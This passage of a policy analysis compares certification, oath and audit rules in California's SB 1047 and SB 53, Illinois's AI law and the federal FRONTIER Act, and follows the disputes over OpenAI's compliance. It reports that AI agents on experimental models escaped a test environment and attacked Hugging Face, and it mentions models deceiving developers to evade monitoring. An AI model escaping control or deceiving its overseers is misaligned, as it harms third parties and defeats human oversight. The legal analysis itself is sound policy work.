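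Wiener's letter also made perjury sound narrower than it is. He called it "an intentional lie", but section 125 of the California Penal Code, the rule on unqualified statements, also covers a signer who asserts something flatly without checking it. The annual certificate invited such statements. The June draft barred a developer from releasing a model while "an unreasonable risk" remained that someone could use it to cause a critical harm, so an officer who certified compliance without qualification was asserting, among much else, that no such risk remained. An officer who believed this after studying the test results would have been safe, but one who signed without reading them would have been in much the same position as Bass, the man with the false prescription.

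So the clause did threaten officers who signed without checking, even if they had not set out to deceive anyone. This hardly seems a defect, since a signature from someone who hasn't looked at the evidence is worth very little. Brookings mentions a more serious worry, that an ambitious prosecutor might use the law aggressively. Even an officer who would win at trial could spend a year and a great deal of money on the case.

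### What California gave up in August

Brookings thought removing the oath might not make much difference, because perjury convictions are rare and California already had civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. Fortune (2024) reported that the amended bill replaced the criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one.

The civil penalty was weaker than that description suggests. For developers, the final bill capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. It allowed these fines only when a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Suppose an officer falsely wrote that the company had tested its model for help with biological weapons, and no such harm or threat followed. Under the June draft, the officer would have committed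 a felony by delivering the certificate. Under the final bill, the Attorney General could have asked a court for an order against the company but could not have fined it.

Auditors had less protection than developers. The final bill required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. An auditor who knowingly made a material misrepresentation risked a fine even if no harm resulted. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* puts the fine at $50,000 per violation. An auditor could have been fined for knowingly repeating a falsehood that the developer's officer had put in the statement of compliance without penalty.

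Some criminal liability may have remained. The summary is correct that the amended bill contained no criminal penalties, but the bill left the rest of California's criminal law in place. Section 115 of the California Penal Code makes it a felony to knowingly offer a false "instrument" for filing in a public office, even if it is unsworn. In *People v. Powers* (California Court of Appeal, 2004), the court held that this covered the operator of a fishing boat who filed a false report of the boat's activity with the Department of Fish and Game. State law required these monthly reports, and officials used them to manage fish stocks.

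A statement of compliance resembles a fishing report because the law would have required a business to send it to a state office that relied on it. But the Powers court observed that California courts have been reluctant to apply section 115 to every document someone files, and the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 1945* quotes that remark for the guidance of judges. No court has decided how section 115 applies to a statement about an AI model. If it does apply, an officer who knowingly lied after the August amendments would still have risked a felony conviction. Removing the oath would then have mattered mostly for officers who signed without checking, because the rule about unqualified statements is part of perjury law and does not appear in the text of section 115.

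Removing the Frontier Model Division may have mattered as much as removing the oath. The Division was supposed to review the certificates and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. Calvin lists three important duties that moved to another state agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. Reviewing the developers' statements was not among them. In exchange, the public gained access to redacted protocols and audit reports, so outsiders could look for errors that no official was checking for.

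### A lie that pays the company but not the officer

A simple calculation shows why the choice between a fine and a prison sentence might matter. The expected cost of a lie is the chance that someone detects it, times the chance that the state can then prove it, times the penalty. **All the numbers below are invented.**

In a hypothetical case, a developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a model, then files a statement falsely claiming that it has finished a biological test. Skipping the test lets it release the model a month early and earn an extra $50 million. A first fine could be at most 10% of the computing cost, or $20 million. A perjury case against the officer would be harder to prove, because the prosecutor must show what the officer knew and meet the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The officer would give up $15 million to avoid three years in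 prison, the middle of the three terms for perjury (two, three or four years) in section 126 of the California Penal Code (2024).

| | Company facing a capped fine | Officer facing prison |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of proof after detection | 50% | 10% |
| Penalty | $20 million | Three years, valued at $15 million |
| Expected cost | $2 million | $300,000 |

The company expects to lose $2 million and gain $50 million, so the lie is profitable. Even if the state caught and proved every lie, the company would pay $20 million and keep $30 million. The final bill's harm requirement lowers the expected fine further, from $2 million to $100,000 if one false statement in 20 leads to harm or an imminent threat.

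Suppose the officer who signs owns 0.1% of the company. Their share of the gain is $50,000 and their share of the expected fine is $2,000, so without an oath they gain $48,000 by signing the false statement. With an oath, they also face a 2% chance of three years in prison. The expected sentence is only about 22 days, but for the officer that risk is equivalent to losing $300,000, far more than they gain. An oath can therefore stop a lie that would profit the company, because the officer who signs it receives so little of the profit.

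The result depends heavily on the chance of proof. If it falls below 1.6%, the officer's expected cost drops under $48,000 and lying becomes profitable again. The low conviction rate that Brookings describes could therefore make the oath useless, but only if officers know how low it is and are willing to take the risk. The formula treats a 2% chance of three years in prison as equal to a 6% chance of one year, and real executives may well not see it that way. The company could also offer the officer a $1 million bonus to lie. That would more than cover the expected cost, but it would leave a record of the payment, and persuading someone to commit perjury is itself a crime.

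### More checking or vaguer wording

An honest officer who swears an oath also risks being wrongly convicted. If the chance of this is 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is $15,000, using the same $15 million valuation. The officer can reduce the risk by checking the test results thoroughly, which might take a team several weeks, or by having a lawyer soften the wording, which might take an hour.

Andreessen Horowitz predicted that lawyers would advise companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. The firm cited research on financial reporting by Joost Impink and colleagues, who found that beyond a certain point, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. The June 5 draft was open to this tactic because it asked for hazardous capabilities that a model "may reasonably possess", and the safest answer would be a long list. The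 draft also asked for test methods and results, which would be harder to pad because a score can be checked against the laboratory's records.

A sworn statement can be perjury even if it is hedged. In *People v. Dixon*, a California Court of Appeal case, an ambulance driver testified after a collision that he "would estimate" his speed at 20 to 30 miles per hour, but later swore that he had been driving at more than 50. He argued that he had given only an estimate, and that nobody could testify directly to what he had believed. The court upheld his perjury conviction, reasoning that otherwise a liar could always escape by adding "in my opinion". The prosecution needed a witness who contradicted his account of the facts, in this case the other driver, and further evidence that he had not believed his own estimate.

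But the rule in Dixon applies only to people who know or believe something different from what they sign. An officer who has avoided the test results can truthfully write that "to the best of my knowledge" the company has complied. An oath that allows this phrase could give executives a reason to learn less about their company's tests, since anything they learn might later be used against them.

The drafts contained two possible remedies. The June draft would have let the Division prescribe the format of the annual certification, so it could have required a plain sentence with no qualifier. The final bill did not require a sworn statement, but it did require the signing officer to describe how they had verified compliance, including the materials they had reviewed and any outside parties they had relied on. An officer who had read nothing would have had to admit it or lie, and that lie would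 be much easier to prove than a false opinion about a model's risks because the company's records would show which files the officer had opened.

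## California's SB 53: public reports and the dispute over OpenAI's compliance

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the annual statement of compliance as well as the oath. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish its own safety rules, follow them and report on each new model, but no officer has to certify anything. A developer can be fined if it breaks its rules or misleads people about them.

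Most of these duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller company whose model passes the computing threshold has to publish only basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

### Writing the rules and reporting on a model

A large developer must first publish a frontier AI framework explaining how the company handles catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The framework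 must cover ten topics, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside testers and the risks of using a model internally.

The law sets no minimum standard for any of these. A developer could choose a very high threshold or plan very little outside testing, as long as it says so. But it must comply with what it publishes. If a developer promises in its framework to run a trial with novices before every release, it breaks the law by skipping the trial, even if the model turns out to be harmless. The developer can change the promise, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

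By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish a transparency report, which can be a system card. The report summarises the company's catastrophic-risk assessments under its framework, their results, how much outsiders were involved and any other steps the framework called for. No report is required if the company keeps the model internal or shares it mainly so that others can evaluate or develop it. Anthropic's Model 2, which only employees used, would not have needed one.

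Because the law requires summaries, a developer that had run the trial with 153 novices could give the completion rates in one sentence and leave out the protocol. It could also redact the list of steps where AI helped most, since the law allows redactions necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. It would have to describe what kind of material it had removed and why, as far as it safely could, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator with a subpoena could then compare that text with the published version.

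### Confidential filings

Some information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates California's response to disasters.

| Document | Deadline | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Material changes within 30 days | Anyone, apart from redactions |
| Transparency report | By the model's release | Anyone, apart from redactions |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | The Office of Emergency Services |
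| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | The Office, which may pass it to other officials |
| Warning of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery | A suitable authority, such as the police |

Journalists cannot obtain the internal-use summaries or the incident reports, because the law exempts both from California's public-records act. From 2027 the Office will publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, but the law requires no such report on internal use. The Office must also review the incident reports that developers send, whereas for the internal-use summaries it must only provide a way to submit them and strictly limit access. The law therefore does not require anyone to check whether a developer's summaries describe its internal testing accurately.

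The law's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Three of the four kinds require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

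In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, for about two and a half days. The Californian broadcaster KQED reported that developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The second point is arguable, because the exclusion covers tests meant to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. But even without the exclusion, OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived it in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The company itself initially makes that judgement.

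OpenAI announced the attack on July 21. A month later it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### False statements and honest mistakes

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to the documents the law requires, so it presumably also covers blog posts and answers to journalists.

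The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company reports that 5.2% of novices succeeded with its model when the true figure was 30%. The company broke the law if it lied, but not if its staff checked the data properly and a hidden software fault caused the error. If its staff made a careless mistake that a routine second check would have caught, the company acted in good faith but perhaps not reasonably, and could be fined. Perjury law would not punish an officer for the same mistake if the officer had studied the figures and believed them.

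The fine depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, so a watchdog group that finds a false statement can only complain. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk violates SB 53 but does not face this fine.

A million dollars is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. At the odds of detection and proof in the last section's invented example, the expected fine for one violation of SB 53 is at most $100,000, while the lie gains the company $50 million. The expected fine under the final version of SB 1047 was the same. The Attorney General could allege several violations, and bad publicity might hurt more than the fine. But a company that looked only at the fine would have little reason to tell the truth.

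### How the bill got weaker

SB 53 was a good deal stronger in the summer of 2025. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a requirement for annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety rules. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The bill would also have required developers to publish their assessments of the risks from internal use, and its ban on misleading statements had no good-faith exception at that point.

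The July bill would have required developers to disclose much more about how far their tests could be trusted. They would have had to say how well outsiders could reproduce their assessments, which is one of the gaps the Foundation Model Transparency Index found in voluntary reports. They would also have had to disclose how much access outside testers had before release, whether the testers were independent, and what limits the developer had placed on what they could tell the public or the government. The final law only requires developers to summarise how much outside evaluators were involved. For pre-release tests, the July bill might have required some of the disclosures that METR had to negotiate with Anthropic.

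By September, amendments had removed the audits and turned the internal-use assessments into confidential summaries. In its analysis of the amended bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also listed a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and called the new enforcement provisions "much more lenient" than those of SB 1047. The amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The committee pointed out that this excluded auditors and red-teamers, whom companies hire to attack a model and find its weaknesses.

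Legislators also narrowed the definition of a critical incident. The July version of the bill included any loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", but the final version covers only death or bodily injury. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained access to five customer datasets. Under the July wording, OpenAI might have had to report the attack within 15 days, though lawyers could have disputed whether copying data damages a property right.

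Anthropic supported the amended bill. It told the legislature that the law would formalise what Anthropic and several competitors already did, and that without a legal duty, competition could push companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error", asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, and wanted the state to pursue only material failures. A year later, the best-known accusation under the law depended on whether an omission from a document was a paperwork error or a sign that a company had skipped a safety assessment.

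### The missing risk tiers

The accusation concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026. The framework sets out risk tiers in four categories: offensive cyber capabilities; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in the framework that it would assess each new model in every category and assign it a tier from one to three. Each tier commits the company to particular safeguards.

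The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, looked for these tiers in three releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. Forlini and Nolan found no mention of the tiers in the system cards, and no section that matched any of the four categories.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had tested the models under its Preparedness Framework, an older set of internal rules that it calls "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements".

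This answer works better for some risk categories than for others. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, which means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself. Anyone who read the card knew what the company thought about that risk, with or without a tier. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. The Astra card reports some alignment evaluations that are relevant to loss of control, but it gives no tier for that risk, so readers can't tell which of the promised safeguards OpenAI believes it has to apply.

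Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers. If it did and left them out of the cards, it followed its framework but probably published deficient transparency reports, because the law requires a summary of assessments made under the framework. If it never assigned them, it broke its own rules, which is a separate and worse violation. OpenAI's reply suggests a third possibility, that it regards the Preparedness Framework tests as fulfilling the promise. That position would be hard to defend if, as Forlini and Nolan report, the framework says the company will assign each model a tier.

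The good-faith exception protects only statements, so it would not excuse a failure to follow the framework. It might protect OpenAI's assurance to *Fortune* that it complies, if the company honestly and reasonably believed so.

The maximum fine is unclear because SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. OpenAI could be fined up to $3 million for three models if each model counted as one violation, or up to $12 million if each missing tier counted separately. The preview might also fall outside the law if OpenAI shared it mainly so that others could evaluate it.

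The Midas Project found the gap by comparing public documents, without a subpoena or a source inside the company. Under a system of confidential certificates, it would have had nothing to compare. But the public documents could not show whether anyone at OpenAI had done the assessments, and nobody there had to sign a statement that the assessments had been done.

If California had required an officer to certify before each release, "We have assigned this model a risk tier in all four categories, as follows", the officer would probably have asked for Astra's tiers in early September. OpenAI would then have had to produce them or change its framework. A broader statement, such as "We have complied with our framework", would have worked less well, because an officer who shared OpenAI's reading of the framework could have signed it in good conscience.

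SB 53 does give employees a way to reveal what outsiders can't see. Staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents can tell the Attorney General if they reasonably believe their company has broken the law, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least every three months, except where a report accuses one of them. An executive who has received such a report will find it harder to claim later that a false statement was an honest mistake. But leaders learn of a skipped assessment this way only if an employee reports it, whereas an officer who had to sign a certificate would have to ask about skipped assessments before every release.

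### Companies that write and interpret their own rules

The Midas Project had once before accused OpenAI of breaking the law, over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment.

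According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that the Midas Project had misread the rule but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". In its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that the model lacked this ability.

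OpenAI may have been right about what it originally meant, but it clarified the rule in the same document that announced a model that might have broken it. A court could reject the company's reading, but only if a case came before it, and an ambiguous rule makes the Attorney General less likely to bring or win one. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini and Nolan that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A company that wants to avoid fines can therefore make few promises or vague ones.

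The law seems to have changed how OpenAI organises its promises. In May, OpenAI described its new framework as an explanation of how its practices align with "emerging legal requirements", including SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to a record of its announcement (2026). It kept using the Preparedness Framework alongside the new one. Keeping a separate document for regulators is attractive because a company can then set ambitious goals in one text and limit its enforceable duties to the other. The arrangement seems to have backfired for OpenAI, since the loss-of-control tier it is accused of leaving out appears only in the document it wrote for the law.

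There is less evidence about other developers. The Midas Project, which tracks changes to the major AI companies' safety policies, says that when a commitment conflicts with releasing a model, companies tend to choose the release. Because the group looks for broken commitments, its findings do not show how often companies keep them. SB 53 does not forbid companies from changing their thresholds, as Anthropic did in 2026, but it does require them to give reasons for material changes to their frameworks, which they did not have to do when these policies were voluntary.

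### The Attorney General's lawsuit

The steps California Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced against OpenAI concern the Hugging Face attack. He opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena on the company at the end of the month. In its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Department of Justice said it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law.

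Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, even though it had missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI itself says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. Bonta also alleges that the company failed to follow its internal policies.

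SB 53 offers only a fine for violations like these, but under the older Unfair Competition Law, Bonta is also asking for court orders to stop the alleged practices, restitution and the surrender of any profits from them. The older law's fines are smaller, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports. The state also doesn't have to show that a misleading statement concerned a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, which would have been hard to argue about an attack that injured nobody.

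In the lawsuit, Bonta says OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The two counts may rest on different definitions, and a court has yet to examine them. If they are comparable, the public had heard of about a third of the cases. The larger number emerged from an investigation the state opened after a major failure, not from a routine filing under SB 53.

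Bonta also complains that OpenAI replied to the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, had published technical and independent reports, and would keep working with the Attorney General's office. Pusateri also said that the lawsuit seemed to single OpenAI out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The San Francisco news site Mission Local notes that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own since July.

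### Trusting and verifying

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the final report of Newsom's working group, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. It warned that transparency alone was not enough, because tobacco companies had misled the public even when good evidence was available, and it called for independent checks on companies' claims. The legislature adopted the report's ideas on transparency and incident reporting but removed the audit requirement. Illinois has since required audits.

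The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The first year fits that prediction reasonably well. Bonta went to court over an attack by hundreds of agents on another company, and has announced no case over the missing tiers. But one year is short, and investigators may still be looking into the tiers.

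Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, advise on how to implement SB 53. They describe the law as an experiment that produces evidence for later policy, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies verify what the companies say. They want California to develop the people and organisations that can evaluate models and check developers' claims, and to ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents. They also say the state must prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. The decisions they consider most urgent include how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

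The recommendation about incidents addresses the weakness that the Hugging Face attack exposed. More detailed frameworks would also help, because an outsider can check a promise to assign one of three tiers far more easily than a promise to manage risk responsibly. But SB 53 lets each developer decide how specific to be, and OpenAI's experience gives the others a reason to be less specific. The Midas Project would have had much weaker grounds for complaint if OpenAI had promised only to "consider" loss of control.

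Ziosi and colleagues also give the law too much credit for verification. SB 53 does not authorise any official to attend a test, inspect raw results or question the staff who ran it before a model's release. The Office of Emergency Services only receives documents. The Attorney General can investigate, but usually only after something has gone wrong or someone has complained, and the Attorney General's office needs people who understand the evidence. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" for this work.

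Qualified people are scarce, and developers want to hire them too. One writer of the Carnegie report has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI.

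## Illinois and the federal FRONTIER Act: the auditor signs

Illinois has adopted the outside audits that California's legislature cut from SB 53. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law, after California and New York, and the first to make developers hire an auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers the three laws very similar apart from the audits. In Illinois, as in California, developers must publish a framework and transparency reports, and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk.

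The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives the same month, would require similar audits nationally. It would also make the largest developers hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. Under both the Illinois and federal measures, an outsider signs a certification rather than the developer's own officers.

### What the Illinois auditor examines

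The audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the audits begin on January 1, 2028, a year after the law takes effect.

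Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the governor's signature, the developer chooses and pays an auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts on the safety of frontier models, but does not need a licence.

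The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of the developer's publications. The developer may forbid copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read everything at its offices. The Illinois text gives the auditor no explicit right to question staff or inspect systems.

The audit covers compliance with a whole section of the law, including the ban on misleading statements. Read literally, this means the auditor must consider whether the developer told the truth about its tests. If a system card reported that 5.2% of novices had succeeded with a model's help, the auditor could ask for the trial records and recount. But the standard is whether the developer "substantially complied", and an auditor in a hurry might check only that the card contains a summary of test results.

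In the report, the auditor describes any material deviations from the law, explains them and recommends improvements. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework. The report must list everyone who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest, the methods and the kind of information reviewed. The lead auditor signs it, "certifying the results of the audit". The Act does not require the lead auditor to sign under oath or penalty of perjury.

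Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, and may still redact the report if they ask for it. The auditor could therefore be the only outsider who sees the full report, unless an investigation forces the developer to hand over more.

An audit of this kind could have settled whether OpenAI assigned its new models the risk tiers it promised, because the auditor could have asked for the tiers. But the auditor might not have done so if they accepted OpenAI's reading of its own framework.

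### The federal bill and the unsigned transparency report

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with four cosponsors. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes it as the core of a 269-page draft that had appeared seven weeks earlier. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. That month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

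The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives developers more duties as they grow. Every frontier developer would publish a transparency report with each new model, including the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments. A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish a framework and undergo an annual audit. A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need the licensed verifier.

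The FRONTIER Act's audit provisions closely follow those of Illinois, including the lead auditor's signature. The federal auditor would have better access, with a right to timely access to records, staff and systems. But the audit would be narrower, covering only whether the developer followed its framework, so the auditor would not have to check that a transparency report was accurate.

Nobody would sign the transparency report. A developer would break the law if it "knowingly" made an inaccurate statement in the report or conveyed a false impression, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The words "false impression" are useful because a developer might mislead readers without writing a false sentence, for example by reporting how many novices finished a trial but hiding evidence that its model had helped them with the hardest steps.

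In other respects the federal rule is weaker than the state ones. California and Illinois ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever the developer makes them, while the federal rule covers only the transparency report. The states can also fine a developer for carelessness, but the federal bill punishes only knowing falsehoods. Its good-faith exception therefore adds little protection, though it might cover a developer that knowingly rounded 5.2% to 5%.

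The federal fines are much larger, at up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. The US Attorney General and any state attorney general who opts in could sue for them. In the hypothetical example used for SB 1047, a lie earns the company $50 million and the overall chance of a fine is 10%. The expected fine would equal that gain if the lie counted as a continuing violation for 500 days, but a court would first have to accept that a false report breaks the law again every day it remains online.

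### Judging whether the framework is good enough

A compliance audit can prove that a developer followed its safety framework, even if the framework is poor. Suppose a framework classified a model as dangerous only if most novices completed a virus-building task with its help. If 30% completed it and the developer released the model, an auditor could truthfully certify that the developer had followed its framework. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes the same point about the FRONTIER Act's audits, which would not closely examine a framework's merits.

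Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. The Under Secretary would also license independent verification organisations to assess whether the largest developers' frameworks, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards were adequate, including for models that only employees use. These assessments would have covered Anthropic's Model 2.

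At least every six months, verifiers would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so a developer could not keep an unwelcome report from the government. By contrast, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's October 2026 review. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and officials could have the Under Secretary review any redaction they thought too broad.

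The verifier's lead partner would sign each report and certify four things:

- The report is accurate and omits nothing material.
- The organisation was qualified to do the assessment.
- It has no conflicts of interest, as federal rules define them.
- The assessment followed the federal rules.

The promise about omissions goes further than an ordinary oath. The verifier would also have to describe any material limits on what it could see, something METR has had to negotiate with Anthropic.

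A developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it would fix any problems. The verifier would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those fixes were adequate, and the developer would send that opinion to the Under Secretary with its own report. If a new capability made an earlier finding invalid, the verifier would have to report this within seven days of reaching that conclusion. This could happen to a low risk rating like Anthropic's, which METR accepted mainly because of the models' limits.

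The verifier would apply the standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a hypothetical model will bring $10 billion in benefits but might contribute to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, which makes the expected loss $100 million, but fails if the chance is 1 in 50, which makes it $20 billion. The standard is hard to apply because no existing test can reliably tell these two probabilities apart for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

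The partner's certification that the report is "accurate" can therefore cover the test scores, the methods and the records the verifier examined. It can also establish that the verifier holds the opinion it gives. Whether the opinion is right depends on estimates that another qualified verifier might reasonably reject.

### What happens if the certification is false

The table compares the three certifications with the unsigned federal transparency report. It lists only the penalties in the Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act, not those under general laws on fraud and false statements.

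| Document | Who signs | What the signature certifies | Penalty for a knowing falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois compliance audit | Lead auditor | The results of the audit | None for the auditor |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | Lead auditor | The results of the audit | None for the auditor |
| FRONTIER Act verifier's report | Verifier's lead partner | Accuracy, no material omissions, qualifications, independence and compliance with federal rules | Loss of the verifier's licence |
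| FRONTIER Act transparency report | Nobody | Nothing | Up to $1 million per day for the developer |

Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have an audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. It sets no fine for the auditor. The final version of California's SB 1047 would have fined auditors for knowingly making material misrepresentations.

The FRONTIER Act forbids verifiers to lie or knowingly omit material facts, but its fines apply only to developers. A verifier that broke the rule would risk losing its licence. Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless a victim could show by "clear and convincing evidence" that the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations might take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt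 them. But immunity also removes one of a private inspector's main reasons to be careful.

Instead, the main pressure on a verifier would have to come from the threat of losing its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if a model the verifier had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, but the developer had failed to make it. This rewards a strict verifier, but also one that recommends every fix it can think of, much as Andreessen Horowitz expected officers to list every risk under SB 1047.

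Existing federal criminal law would probably fill part of the gap. A verifier's report would go to the Department of Commerce, so prosecutors could charge a partner who knowingly certified a false one under section 1001, the law against lying to the federal government, even without an oath. The new crime described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* is wilfully violating an emergency order to suspend or restrict a dangerous model, not certifying a false report.

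The case is harder when the developer has deceived an honest auditor. Suppose an engineer invents the results of a trial, and the auditor finds the records in order and certifies them. The auditor has not knowingly said anything false. Illinois could perhaps fine the developer, since its ban on misleading statements is not limited to public ones and so presumably covers what a company tells its auditor. The corresponding federal ban covers only transparency reports.

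The largest developers would face a stricter federal rule when they report to the government on a verifier's findings. The bill allows a fine for any "material misrepresentation or omission" in that report, even if the developer did not know about it and acted in good faith. A careless error could therefore cost a developer more in this filing than in its public report on the same model.

A short certificate from a named officer of the developer would help an honest auditor. The officer would certify that the auditor had received complete and genuine records of every test within the audit's scope, which the company knows but the auditor has to take partly on trust. The auditor would still judge compliance. Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act requires such a certificate.

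### A certificate linked to immunity

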